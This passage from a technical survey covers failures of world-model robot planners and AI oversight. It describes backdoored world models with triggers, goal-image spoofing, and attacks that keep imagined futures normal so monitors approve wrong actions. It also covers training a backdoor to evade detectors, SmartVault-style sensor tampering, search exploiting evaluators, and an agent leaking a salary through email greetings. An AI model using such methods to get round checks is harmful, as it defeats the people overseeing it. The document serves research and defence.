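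For a plan with H blocks of actions, let s(aₜ) be the sum of block t. The mismatch is

r = (1/H) Σ ‖g(ẑₜ, ẑₜ₊₁) − s(aₜ)‖²,

and the planner ranks candidates by

ĉ + β (σ_c/σ_r) r

instead of by ĉ alone. The factor σ_c/σ_r, the ratio of the standard deviations of the two quantities over the current candidates, puts them on the same scale. Tian and colleagues chose the weight β on about 50 separate problems for each task. The check changes a wrong choice into a right one when the bad plan's extra mismatch, multiplied by the weight, outweighs its advantage in predicted cost. It therefore does not need to recognise a bad plan on its own, only to push it down the ranking.

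On Wall, the check raised the success of the final plan from 0.39 to 0.76 and cut the adversarial rate to 10%. On Cube, success rose from 0.64 to 0.79. The planner took at most 3.1% longer, and the world model needed no retraining. Stopping the search early, at whichever round turned out best, raised success to only 0.56 on Wall and 0.68 on Cube.

Tian and colleagues also measured how much of the predicted cost difference between two candidates appeared in their true costs. On Wall without the check, this was 85% on average at round 10 but only 44% at round 20, so by then most of the predicted difference was error. With the check, it was still 80% at round 20.

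The idea of adding such a mismatch to the cost comes from *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026), which reports better planning with four world models on six tasks. ACID compares single actions instead of sums of actions. When Tian and colleagues tried ACID's target with their own network, the success rate was 0.64 on Wall and 0.71 on Cube, higher than with no check but lower than with the check on sums. The two methods check the same thing if the model predicts a state after every action.

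In the six settings with a low adversarial rate, the check brought no significant gain, and in five of them the success rate fell. On PushT with JEPA-WM, it dropped from 0.67 to 0.52. Tian and colleagues advise against adding the check to such planners, so a designer should measure the adversarial rate first. On Reacher, where the adversarial rate was 47%, success rose only from 0.37 to 0.41. Reacher's arm is driven by torques and does not move by the sum of its actions, so checking that sum is a poor test.

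The search can also find bad plans that score well on the check, because it now minimises the mismatch along with the cost. On Wall, raising the number of search rounds from 30 to 60 lowered success with the check from 0.76 to 0.65. More search again made the choice worse, though success was still far above the 0.28 without the check. In principle, the check could also miss wrong predictions because the predictor receives each action as an input. Its output may carry traces of the action even where the predicted motion is wrong, and the network could then recover the action correctly. The check improves the ranking of plans but does not guarantee anything about an individual plan.

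### What replanning hides

Most benchmarks report success with replanning, which gives a planner a second chance after a bad plan. On Wall, the standard procedure stops each search after 10 rounds, just before the decline begins, and Tian and colleagues counted successes after the second plan. The ordinary planner then reached 0.88 and the planner with the check 0.89. The ordinary planner was less reliable and the check more useful than these scores suggest, since first plans succeeded on only 54% of the problems without the check, against 66% with it. On Cube, the check still raised success from 0.70 to 0.81 after replanning.

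Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, counted failures after each plan in 600 episodes of two navigation tasks, Wall and PointMaze. With the standard planner, failures fell from 179 after the first plan to 33 after the third. In these tasks, a dot on the wrong side of a wall can turn back and head for the door. On PushT, where a bad push can leave the block in an awkward position, failures with one of the models fell only from 23 to 19 in 150 episodes.

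Replanning helps only if the first plan leaves the robot in a viable state. It cannot help once the hospital robot has rolled into the closed passage or hit someone. To judge a planner's safety, one would therefore want the first plan's failure rate and a record of what happened during the episode, rather than the success rate at the end.

### When more search helps

Planners also fail because they have not searched well enough. Jia and colleagues distinguish search failures from scoring failures by taking a failed task with a known solution and computing the model's predicted cost for that solution. If this cost is lower than that of every recorded candidate, the planner would have preferred the solution if it had found it, so the failure was in the search. If some candidate's predicted cost is the same or lower, the failure was in the scoring.

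On PushT with DINO-WM, the search caused 29 of 34 failures. A search with four times as many candidates raised the number of solved tasks from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, the scoring caused all 67 failures. The larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks, but the number solved fell from 45 to 43.

The cost itself was sound on Metaworld as long as it used real outcomes. Given the image that the simulator actually reached, it ranked a successful plan above a failed one for the same task 98% of the time. Given the model's predictions, it did so 25% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. The known solutions had a true cost of zero and a typical predicted cost of 0.58, while the planner's failing choices had a predicted cost of 0.32. (A score can also mislead when every prediction is right, for example when the goal lies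 too far ahead, as Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, found with a perfect simulator.)

When the model ranks plans this poorly, ignoring its ranking can work better. For each of 168 new Metaworld tasks, Jia and colleagues retrieved the 30 most relevant segments of recorded demonstrations. Letting the model choose among these segments solved at most 87 tasks, while carrying out their average, without the model, solved 127. The average also did better when success depended only on the object's final position. But the retrieval used the hand's goal position, and without that information averaging solved only 13 tasks. On Wall, averaging solved only 3 of 64 tasks, because the average of several paths through a door may not pass through the door.

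The most common kind of failure can change with the model even when the task stays the same. Jia and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of DINO-WM's predictor on PushT, as engineers do to fit a model onto a small computer. On their development tasks, the share of failures due to scoring rose from 22% at full precision to 91% at 4 bits. Testing a planner with the full model therefore does not reliably show how it will fail with a compressed one.

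On Wall, Tian and colleagues found that longer searches make the plan worse, while Jia and colleagues attribute 19 of 25 failures to too little search. They can both be right if the model gives the lowest cost to a path straight through the door, a higher cost to the failing final plan, and a higher one still to an earlier plan that worked. A search that has already narrowed onto the failing plan won't find the path through the door by running longer. Where the search starts seems to matter more here than how long it runs. On Tian and colleagues' problems, tripling the candidates in each round raised success only from 0.39 to 0.45. When Jia and colleagues started the search from recorded movements, it solved 59 of 64 tasks, up from 39.

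The standard planner draws each of the five actions in a block independently, so they partly cancel and the agent jitters more than it travels. Yin and colleagues instead drew one action and repeated it five times. With three world models and the same number of candidate plans, this reduced failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes. At least 55% of the reported failures were therefore avoidable without changing the model (95% lower limit 38%). They count both missed solutions and overrated plans as search faults, so this figure does not show which was more common.

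The same change backfired in a planner that carries out the single best-scored candidate instead of the mean of the best 30. On 24 PushT tasks, 35.4% of its planned movements then fell outside the range of the training data, compared with 0.7% for the cross-entropy method. It solved 6 tasks, while the cross-entropy method solved 21. Its typical predicted cost was 0.132, but the actual cost was 0.535. The two planners also search in different ways, so averaging may not explain the whole difference. The result is still what we would expect from the optimizer's curse, because the top candidate is the most likely to be ranked so highly because of an error, and averaging it with 29 others dilutes that error.

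### Several models, or the whole path

An ensemble is a set of models trained separately for the same task. If their errors differ, a plan that one model scores too well will usually get a worse score from the others. Lu and colleagues put the costs from three copies of a model on a common scale, average them, and add a penalty where the copies disagree. On PushT with LeWorldModel, this raised success with replanning from 89.6% for a single copy to 92.0%. A single copy given three times as many candidates reached only 89.3%, so the gain did not come from the extra computing. The method takes about three times as long to plan, 74 seconds per plan instead of 24 in one setting.

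An ensemble can't remove an error that all its members share, so agreement between models trained on the same mislabelled positions is weak evidence that a plan is sound. Lu and colleagues found that at most 28% of the ranking error differed between copies trained by the same method. On Wall, Tian and colleagues reached 0.61 with an ensemble of five predictors and 0.76 with the round-trip check.

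Another limitation of the standard cost is that it depends only on the predicted final state. This matters more for safety than for these benchmarks. Two plans that end at the same spot in the ward have the same cost, even if one takes the hospital robot through the operating theatre and the other takes it around the outside. A rule about where the robot may go on the way therefore doesn't affect the ranking.

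*Traj-LeWM* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) extends LeWorldModel with a learned cost for the whole path. A small network assigns each step a cost based on the current latent state, the change to the next state, the remaining difference from the goal and the time elapsed. The path cost is the average over all steps. The network is trained to give expert trajectories lower costs than artificially disturbed ones and failed ones from the planner that uses only the endpoint. Ranking plans by both path and endpoint costs raised success from 96% to 99% on PushT, from 74% to 88% on Cube, from 86% to 93% on Reacher and from 87% to 94% on TwoRoom.

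In a separate test, they paired successful and failed plans whose endpoint costs were nearly equal. The path cost ranked the successful plan first in 83% to 94% of these pairs, depending on the task. The path cost alone had an average success rate of 80.3%, compared with 89.0% for the endpoint cost, so it works as a supplement to the endpoint cost.

A path cost of this kind measures how closely a plan resembles expert behaviour, which is still far from checking a trajectory-level property. Expert demonstrations do not specify which rooms are forbidden. The cost is also averaged over the steps, so one forbidden step among 25 carries only a twenty-fifth of the weight, while a safety rule would reject the whole plan. Because the cost is learned, a long enough search may also find paths that score better than they should.

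Huang and colleagues also tested the path cost on a real robot arm. This is one of the few experiments here that count collisions as well as missed goals. On 20 short tasks, the arm succeeded 14 times with the path cost and 10 times without it, and collisions ended two runs with it and four without. A difference of two collisions could easily be chance, and they call the trial preliminary.

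## Can an attacker change the ranking of plans while the predictions still look right?

An attacker can change the ranking of plans for at least one published world model by slightly altering the goal image, which leaves the predicted outcome of every plan unchanged. An earlier attack disturbs the ranking by putting a patch on the camera image, but it is weaker evidence because the patch also changes the predictions.

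The planners that Tian and colleagues tested chose adversarial plans even with no attacker present. Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker could cause ranking errors deliberately, by leaving most imagined futures plausible and changing only the order of the few that determine which plan is chosen. They use the term "trajectory-ranking integrity" for the requirement that a planner never rank a dangerous imagined future above a safe one.

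Small changes to the scores can sometimes change which plan ranks first. Suppose the hospital robot's planner ranks routes only by time, and correctly predicts 60 seconds for the main corridor and 63 seconds for a route through the closed passage. An attacker who adds 2 seconds to the first prediction and subtracts 2 from the second sends the robot into the passage, although both predictions are still within 2 seconds of the truth. But if the planner adds a 1,000-second penalty for entering the passage, changes of a few seconds can't send the robot there. An attacker has to change some scores a lot to make a planner choose a heavily penalised plan.

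### A patch on the camera image

In *TRAP*, Duan, Zhang and Luo (2026) design a small image patch to disturb the ranking. Their attacker knows the world model completely but changes neither its weights nor its training data. They reason that a few high-scoring futures decide what an agent does, so they adjust the patch until the model gives lower scores to the highest-scoring parts of its predicted futures. The same patch then appears in every camera image.

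They tested it on TD-MPC2, which compares candidate plans while it runs, and DreamerV3, one of the Dreamer systems. The table compares their patch with a random one on some of the tasks. The last two columns give the share of episodes in which the return (total reward) was lower with the patch than without it.

| System | Task | Return lost, random patch | Return lost, TRAP | Lower return, random patch | Lower return, TRAP |
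|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | cheetah-run | 9.3% | 98.4% | 90.0% | 100% |
| TD-MPC2 | walker-walk | 1.9% | 92.4% | 64.0% | 100% |
| TD-MPC2 | hopper-hop | 51.2% | 99.8% | 95.0% | 100% |
| DreamerV3 | Crafter | −0.1% | 63.2% | 43.9% | 98.1% |
| DreamerV3 | walker-walk | −0.2% | 18.5% | 48.0% | 100% |
| DreamerV3 | dog-run | −0.3% | 9.8% | 50.0% | 77.2% |
| DreamerV3 | Breakout | 97.1% | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
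| DreamerV3 | Seaquest | 97.2% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |

The attacker's patch cut TD-MPC2's average return on cheetah-run, where a simulated animal has to run forwards, from 635 to 10. A random patch did far less damage on this task, so the design of the patch matters.

The last two columns make the attack look stronger than it is. Duan and colleagues count any lower return as a success for the attacker. Returns vary from one episode to the next, so even a harmless patch will count as a success about half the time, as the random patch did on walker-walk and dog-run with DreamerV3. On the Atari video games, including Breakout and Seaquest, the random patch was nearly as harmful as the designed one, possibly because DreamerV3 can't play these games with part of the screen covered.

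The DreamerV3 results also can't come from a changed ranking of plans at run time, because DreamerV3's trained policy acts without comparing plans. The patch must instead change the latent state that the policy receives. Only the three TD-MPC2 tasks test the idea on a system that ranks plans as it acts.

Even there, the predictions changed along with the ranking. Duan and colleagues compared the latent states that a model imagined with and without the patch, and found that the distance between them grew quickly over the first few imagined steps and stayed large. The order of the imagined futures also changed, but we would expect that whenever the predictions change, so it doesn't show that the patch works mainly through the ranking.

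How they made the patch doesn't show whether the ranking matters either. The procedure lowers the scores of the best-scoring steps within each imagined future, but it never compares one future with another. If every future lost the same amount, the ranking would stay the same. When they removed the part of the procedure that lowers the top scores, the attack almost stopped working, which they take as support for their account. But none of the remaining parts pushes scores down, so we would expect this attack to fail without it whether or not the ranking matters. A better comparison would be a patch that lowers all scores equally, or one that only corrupts the predicted states. Wang and colleagues likewise point out that optimising a ranking objective doesn't show that a corrupted ranking is the only cause of the failure.

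A low reward also doesn't necessarily mean harm. A return near zero on cheetah-run means that the simulated animal hardly moves forwards, which could be the safest outcome for a real robot. Liu and colleagues cite the patch as direct evidence that attackers can target rankings. It is good evidence that an attacker can ruin a planner's performance, but much weaker evidence that an attacker can make a planner prefer a dangerous plan while its predictions stay accurate.

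### A tampered world model

Duan and colleagues call their patch a backdoor attack, although they plant nothing in the model. The term usually means tampering with a model before others use it, so that a particular signal, called the trigger, later sets off hidden behaviour. Riaño, Abad and colleagues did this to world models in *When the World Lies* (2026). Their attacker publishes a tampered model and then loses all access to it. The victim downloads the model and uses it with a planner, goals and data that the attacker has no access to.

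One version targets LeWorldModel. When a trigger such as a red patch appears in the camera image, the encoder maps the image to a latent region the attacker chose. The attacker has also shaped the predicted costs in that region so that the planner's search selects the attacker's chosen action. Riaño and colleagues did this by imitating the planner's search during training and rewarding the model when the search picked that action.

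On Reacher, the tampered model succeeded 78% of the time without the trigger, close to the original model's 81%. With the trigger, it succeeded 10.7% of the time, and 95% of the triggered steps were steered, meaning the action pointed closely in the attacker's direction. On PushT, the trigger cut success from 82% to 1.3%.

They then trained a model without the term that rewards the planner's choice, and the share of steered steps on Reacher fell from 95% to 0%. This is better evidence for a ranking attack than the patch provides, because it isolates the part of training that targets the planner's choice. To control the planner, the attacker had to change which plan it ranked best as well as give it a false starting state.

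But without that term, triggered success was only 4%, even lower than with it. The term gave the attacker control over the action, but the trigger ruined the task either way, so an attacker who only wants the robot to fail doesn't need to target the ranking. The red patch alone accounts for part of the failure, since it lowered success on Reacher from 81% to 52% in an untampered model.

Changing the planner's settings doesn't stop the attack. Riaño and colleagues ran the same tampered Reacher model with 128 to 512 candidate plans per round and 5 to 50 rounds of search, and the attack still steered at least 81% of triggered steps. The search was finding the plans that the model rated best, but those ratings were wrong.

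In a separate audit, Riaño and colleagues compared four tampered models with seven untampered ones on clean data. Three of the tampered models fell within the normal range on every measure, including one-step prediction error, and the fourth stood out clearly. However, the audit appears to use a different kind of model from the experiment without the planner term. It measures how well a model reconstructs images, which LeWorldModel doesn't do, so its results seem to come from the Dreamer-type models. The main evidence that the tampered LeWorldModel behaves normally is its success rate without the trigger, which stayed close to the original model's on three of the four tasks and dropped from 90% to 82% on PushT.

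The Dreamer-type attack works even though the agent doesn't rank plans at run time. The victim trains a new policy on futures predicted by the tampered model, and the policy learns to take the attacker's action in the chosen latent region. On a walking task, the trigger cut this policy's return from 961 to 42. A policy trained with an untampered model scored 940 with and without the trigger.

In both versions, the tampered model looks normal only while the trigger is absent. When the trigger appears, the encoder misrepresents the scene, so every prediction starts from an incorrect representation. Tests on clean data miss the attack because they never include the trigger. This attack is a different problem from a planner that ranks accurate predictions badly.

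### The same predictions with a different goal

Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, left LeWorldModel untouched and altered the goal image instead. In the planner's cost, ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖², the goal image affects only the encoded goal z_g. If an attacker replaces z_g with a false goal z′, the cost of a plan changes by

2ẑ_H · (z_g − z′) + ‖z′‖² − ‖z_g‖².

The last two terms are the same for every plan, so they don't affect the ranking. The first term favours plans that the model predicts will end further towards the false goal. The predictor never receives the goal image, so the attack doesn't change its prediction for any given plan. The attack does change which plans rank highest in each round, so the search then samples different plans.

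Bhosikar and colleagues changed no pixel by more than 4 of its 255 brightness levels, so the altered image looked the same as the original. On PushT, they tried to make the encoder represent the T-shaped block as about 17 pixels from its true goal position. Success fell from 87.0% to 32.3% over 300 episodes. Random noise with twice the limit left success almost unchanged, at 87.7%. Giving the planner an unaltered image of the false goal lowered success to 18.3%, so the hidden change caused most of the drop that openly swapping the goal did.

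The failures also went in the attacker's direction. When the limit was 8 levels instead of 4, the block ended closer to the false position than to the true one in 65% of episodes.

PushT may be especially easy to attack because the block dominates the latent distance. Moving the block one pixel shifts the encoded state about three times as far as moving the disc one pixel. But at the same limit of 8 levels, success also fell from 86% to 30% on TwoRoom and from 61% to 26% on Reacher. On Cube it fell only from 70% to 53%, although the encoder was just as vulnerable. In 73% of the Cube episodes, the cube started close enough to the goal already, so a false goal had less effect on success.

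These results establish the claim only for attacks that change the goal. A ranking depends on the goal as well as on the predictions, so an attacker can corrupt it while every prediction stays as accurate as before. Anyone who inspects only the predictions will find nothing wrong. The planner still ranks plans sensibly, but for the wrong goal, because the encoder has misread an image. None of these experiments shows an attacker reordering plans through the camera image while the predictions made from that image stay accurate.

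Suppose a false goal makes the hospital robot rank a route through the operating theatre first. The model still predicts correctly that the route enters the theatre, so a checker that applies the rule to the whole predicted trajectory can block it. If the attacker alters the camera image instead, the model starts from a false position, and a checker that relies on the same predictions also works from that false position. Bhosikar and colleagues found altered camera images about as damaging as false goals on PushT, with success down to 35.3%. They don't report how either attack affects a safety rule.

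The attacker needs full knowledge of the encoder, access to the digital image, and a picture of the false goal. Bhosikar and colleagues produced this picture with the simulator or, for Reacher, took it from recorded frames. They did not test whether a printed picture would work in front of a real camera.

### When the imagined future looks normal but the action is wrong

A world-action model predicts future images and chooses actions within one network, usually without comparing candidate plans. Some designers hope that a person or a monitor could inspect the imagined future and reject the action if that future looks wrong. *BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) tested whether small changes to the camera image could make the action fail while the imagined future stayed close to normal.

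In LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, one such model succeeded 98.1% of the time without an attack. An attack designed to disturb only the action lowered this to 61.5%, and one that also tried to preserve the imagined future lowered it to 63.0%. Random noise of the same size lowered it to 71.0%, so noise alone could account for about three-quarters of each drop. The second attack also did not preserve the imagined future well. When Li and colleagues compared the two attacks at similar strength, the imagined future's average distance from the normal prediction was 13.04 under the second attack and 14.01 under the first, a difference of only 7%.

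*SteerTrace* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack with about half the permitted change per pixel and found that it lowered task success little more than noise did. On the FastWAM-Joint model, average success across the four groups of LIBERO tasks was 86% under the attack and 88% under noise.

Their own attack is more convincing evidence. It adds one fixed pattern to every image to push the arm in a direction the attacker has chosen, and is again designed to keep the imagined future normal. With full access to the model and the same small limit, it cut FastWAM-Joint's success rate on LIBERO to at most 1%. By their main measure, the imagined futures differed less from normal than they did under random noise.

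Dai and colleagues then compared the model's imagined futures with the arm's actual movements from 200 starting states. In 186 of them, the imagined future was closer to the movement the arm would have made without the attack than to the one it actually made. On average, the arm's hand ended 13.3 centimetres from where it would otherwise have been. A monitor that checked only the imagined future could easily have approved these actions. The attack was less able to preserve the imagined futures on RoboTwin, a second set of tasks, where it changed them more than noise did in every model.

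They also traced how the attack reaches the action. FastWAM-Joint chooses its action using both the current image and the imagined future. When the attack was not designed to preserve the imagined future, replacing the model's internal data about that future with clean data removed 64% of the attack's effect. When it was, the same replacement removed only 12%, while replacing the data about the current image removed 99%. The second attack worked mainly through the data about the current image, so an observer could learn little about the action by inspecting the imagined future.

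In this attack, the predictions look normal while the actions are wrong, but no ranking changes because these models don't rank plans. A planner that scores candidate plans by their imagined futures depends on those futures to choose its actions, so corrupting them can change its choice. Chen, Ji and Guo (2026) corrupted imagined futures in *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*. Success fell only from 97.8% to 96.6% for a policy that used the imagined future as one input among several. It fell from 55% to 5% for a planner that chose actions by their imagined futures, under a much smaller change to the image. The planner result comes from one task with 20 runs per setting, and the policy used a different model, so the comparison is only suggestive.

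### What the defences leave in place

Duan and colleagues tried simple image filters against their patch, including blurring and compression. All of them weakened the attack, but none stopped it.

Repairing a tampered model is hard because the steering can fade while the damage stays. The table shows Riaño and colleagues' results on Reacher with LeWorldModel. The person making the repair has only clean data and doesn't know the trigger. Pruning switches off some of the network's units, and distillation retrains the model to imitate a briefly repaired copy of itself.

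| Repair | Steered steps | Success with trigger | Success without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 10.6% | 78% |
| Further training on clean data | 39.2% | 8% | 81% |
| Pruning 10%, then further training | 38.7% | 7% | 82% |
| Adversarial pruning, 20% | 61.5% | 5% | 77% |
| Adversarial pruning, 80% | 23.1% | 16% | 32% |
| Distillation | 27.2% | 5% | 67% |

After further training, the robot still failed 92% of the time when the trigger appeared, compared with 48% for an untampered model, so most of the damage remained. Someone who measured only the steering might conclude that the training had removed more than half the problem.

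In the Dreamer-type model, the attack still steered every triggered step after ordinary further training. Much more aggressive training removed the fault, but the tampered model's return was then 670 with the trigger and 648 without it, compared with 961 before the repair. The same aggressive training reduced an untampered model's return to 156, so a victim who doesn't know whether a model has been tampered with would risk ruining a good one.

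A defender can also try to detect the trigger when it appears. Riaño and colleagues blended each camera image with eight clean ones and checked whether the planner kept choosing the same action. A strong trigger still controls the action after blending, while a normal scene produces varied actions. The test perfectly separated images with the red patch from clean ones, scoring 1.00 where guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.72 on a fainter trigger spread over the whole image. The test also takes nine times as much planning computation.

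Comparing the encoder's outputs instead took less computation and scored 1.00 on both triggers. But when Riaño and colleagues trained a tampered model to behave normally on blended images, the score dropped to 0.49, and the trigger still worked in 96% of episodes. A detector that catches known attacks may therefore miss an attack by someone who knows how the detector works.

LeWorldModel has a built-in monitor that compares each predicted state with the next observation and flags a large difference as surprise. In Bhosikar and colleagues' tests, it caught every case in which a single camera image had been altered. When the attacker altered all the images consistently, it caught 57% of attacks limited to changes of 4 brightness levels, with false alarms on 5% of normal sequences. It can't catch an altered goal image, because the model never predicts the goal. Bhosikar and colleagues suggest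 comparing the goal image with the first camera image, or training the encoder to resist small changes, but tested neither.

Chen and colleagues built a detector for corrupted imagined futures that also scored 1.00, and in a small test an attacker could evade it only by no longer corrupting the predictions. The detector looks for damaged predictions, so it would miss the goal-image attack, which doesn't damage them. A detector can even help an attacker who wants to stop the robot. When Chen and colleagues attacked a safety gate based on such a detector, task success dropped by 18 to 39 percentage points.

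Even a perfect detector doesn't supply a safe action. Riaño and colleagues point out that a controller has to send a command at every step, so it can't decline to answer when an image looks suspicious. A check that compares predictions with observations also comes too late to prevent the first affected action. In one of their Reacher tests, the arm resumed and completed its task as soon as the trigger disappeared, but a simulated arm moving in empty space can't do anything irreversible.

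The delay matters more for a robot on a collision course. The fast robot in the earlier braking example hits the wall if the alarm comes one second late, even though the detector correctly detected the attack and the brakes work. It therefore has to follow the braking rule before any alarm sounds. It also needs to measure its distance to the wall with a sensor other than the camera under attack, such as a laser scanner.

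## What if the predictions are right and the plan exploits the evaluator?

A planner can choose a harmful plan even when its world model predicts every outcome correctly. The fault then lies in the evaluator, the part of the planner that scores predicted futures. If the evaluator overrates some futures, a thorough search will tend to find plans that lead to them. By contrast, the adversarial plans on the Wall task failed because the model's predictions were wrong.

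### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with a camera and many machines. The machines are too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system chooses the actions. A world model takes the camera's recent images and a candidate plan, and predicts what the camera will show. People rate some of these predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system carries out the plan with the best predicted rating.

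Suppose one plan places a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera lens while a thief walks off with the real one. The model correctly predicts that the video will show a diamond sitting safely in its place. People rate the video highly, and the system may well choose the plan.

The evaluator receives only the video, much as a per-step check may receive only part of the state, so it must give the same score to any two futures that look the same on camera. Better predictions don't help, because even with ε equal to zero, the earlier guarantee that a planner's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best candidate only ensures that the planner chooses a candidate whose video gets the highest score.

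More cameras would make tampering harder, and Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install several independent sensors. But they don't want to rely on this, because a sufficiently complicated plan might defeat every sensor, and the owner would have to keep adding more to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

They would rather use the information already in the world model. To predict that the camera will show a photograph, the model must represent the photograph somewhere in its calculations. Another network, called the reporter, could read those calculations and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People would train the reporter on scenes simple enough that they could be sure of the answers.

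Two different reporters would pass this training. One translates the model's internal representation into an answer, and the other predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. In simple scenes both give the right answer, so the training data can't distinguish them. When the plan involves the photograph, the first reporter answers "no" and the second answers "yes". If the people who labelled the data made mistakes, the second reporter fits the data better because it reproduces those mistakes.

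Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe a plausible case in which it fails, even an unlikely one. Their argument therefore shows that this training offers no guarantee, but it doesn't show how often the training would produce the wrong reporter in practice.

### Can an evaluator withstand the search?

Some alignment researchers object to the basic design, in which one component proposes plans and another grades them. A search for the highest-rated plan may select one that misleads the evaluator instead of one that protects the diamond. The optimizer's curse therefore applies to the evaluator's errors as well as to prediction errors.

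On this view, the evaluator has to be right about every plan the search might reach. A robot with four possible moves at each step has about 10¹⁵ possible 25-step plans, and the search could choose a bad one if the evaluator badly overrates even one of them. Judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one, but perhaps not when the inventor knows how the judge works and is looking for blind spots. Even a panel of experts with years to study each plan could be fooled by one containing a persuasive but false argument.

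The critics would prefer to train a system that values diamonds themselves. It would still sometimes misjudge how many diamonds a plan protects, but it would have no reason to look for plans that fool its own estimates, since those plans protect no diamonds. Similarly, someone choosing how to spend an afternoon may misjudge a plan, but doesn't normally look for the plan they would overestimate most.

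Defenders of evaluators reply that this only moves the problem to training, because training a system to value diamonds depends on someone's judgements about what the system has done. A trainer who mistakes a photograph for a diamond and rewards the system for it may produce a system that values photographs. The critics answer that slightly wrong values can still lead to good decisions, whereas one large error in an evaluator can ruin the result of a full search. The defenders doubt that slightly wrong values are harmless, because a capable system would pursue them just as hard.

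They also argue that an evaluator can have errors, as long as this particular planner can't find them. They would let the evaluator examine the planner's reasoning as well as the finished plan, and have it reject any plan that makes the planner more capable without improving the evaluator to match. They doubt that considering only two or three plans is safer in itself, because some process had to select them.

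So the disagreement is largely about how hard the system searches and whether the evaluator is reliable enough for that much search. As a rough example, suppose 1% of candidate plans are dangerous shortcuts that would get the best score, and a safety checker misses 1% of them. Then one candidate in 10,000 is a dangerous plan that passes the check. A planner that draws ten candidates at random will choose such a plan about 0.1% of the time. With 9,000 candidates, that rises to 59%. To bring the larger search back to 0.1%, the checker could miss only about one dangerous plan in 90,000.

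*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, adds that a system is more likely to exploit its evaluator when the evaluator's output directly supplies the training signal than when the system's goal is largely independent of that output. This is a reason to keep a safety checker's verdicts out of the score. But doing so doesn't solve the problem in the calculation, where the planner doesn't optimise for the checker's approval and just picks the best of the plans that passed.

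### Choosing at random among the better plans

A designer who can't improve the evaluator can limit the search instead. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed doing this with a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the need for it with a system that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution D over plans, such as the routes that hospital porters take. It ranks these plans by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its probability under D. When q is 1, it imitates the porters. When q is close enough to zero, it always picks the highest-scoring route that any porter takes.

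Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer picks plan a. With q at 0.1, it discards nine-tenths of the probability and scales up the rest by ten, so no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as before. In general,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be any cost that the score leaves out, as long as it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a).

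The expected hidden harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted plans. If porters cause an injury on one trip in 1,000, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 does so on at most one trip in 100. This bound holds for any score, even one that an attacker has chosen, and the designer doesn't need to know what the hidden harm is.

A similar bound holds for a planner that draws ten plans from D and takes the best. It can only choose a plan that comes up in one of the ten draws, so any given plan is at most ten times as likely to be chosen as it is to come up in a single draw. The cross-entropy method has no such protection, because it starts from random movements that there is no particular reason to trust and then shifts toward those that score highest.

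### One choice or five

The factor 1/q applies to each choice the quantilizer makes. If it chooses once among complete five-step plans with q at 0.1, the expected hidden cost rises at most tenfold. If it chooses separately at each of five steps, every step can become ten times as likely, and the bound for the sequence is

Q(a₁, …, a₅) ≤ D(a₁, …, a₅)/q⁵,

which allows the cost to rise by a factor of 100,000.

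This worst case can happen. Suppose each of five steps has ten equally likely options, and just one of the 100,000 possible sequences does harm, costing €1 million. Under the trusted distribution, the expected cost is €10. A quantilizer that chooses once among whole sequences raises it to at most €100. But if the option from the harmful sequence scores highest at every step, a quantilizer that chooses step by step will always pick that sequence, and the expected cost will be €1 million.

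The increase is so large because the harm depends on a combination of steps. If the steps are independent and each adds its own harm, choosing them separately raises the total at most tenfold. If the harm depends on a combination, keeping the increase to a factor of ten over five separate choices requires a q of about 0.63, which discards only the worst 37% of options at each step. For 200 steps, q would have to be about 0.989, and the quantilizer would do little more than imitate.

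An office agent could leak a salary this way. Suppose it normally begins emails with "Hi" or "Hello" equally often. Twenty greetings can encode a 20-bit number, enough for any whole-euro salary up to about a million. Under the trusted distribution, the chance that they encode one particular salary is about one in a million. If the score for each email slightly favours the greeting that continues the code, a quantilizer with q at 0.5 that chooses separately for each email will encode the salary with certainty, and a check on single emails would find nothing wrong.

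### What the trusted plans have to be like

The bound is useful only if the trusted plans do little harm that the score omits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, assumes that human demonstrations lose at most k on average through whatever the score omits. *When to use quantilization* explains the reasoning for this kind of assumption, which is that teachers may forget to mention some failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. If the omitted factors can only reduce performance, a quantilizer's expected performance is at least its expected score minus k/q. Carey restates Taylor's proof that no other kind of strategy has a better guarantee in this case.

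The guarantee disappears if the score also omits benefits of unlimited size. Suppose porters sometimes knock over equipment and sometimes stop to help a patient who has fallen, and the two balance out on average, so k is zero. A quantilizer that favours the fastest trips may still select trips where equipment was knocked over while excluding those where a porter stopped to help. The selected trips can then be much worse than the average one. Carey proves that only plain imitation has any guarantee in this setting.

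Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In the first, a car should leave a valley as quickly as possible, but the score rewards it for being far to the right. In the second, a one-legged robot should hop forwards, but the score rewards leaning forwards. In the third, a pinball game, a player can earn points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer doesn't want. The demonstrations consisted of 901, 3,835 and 380 recorded runs respectively.

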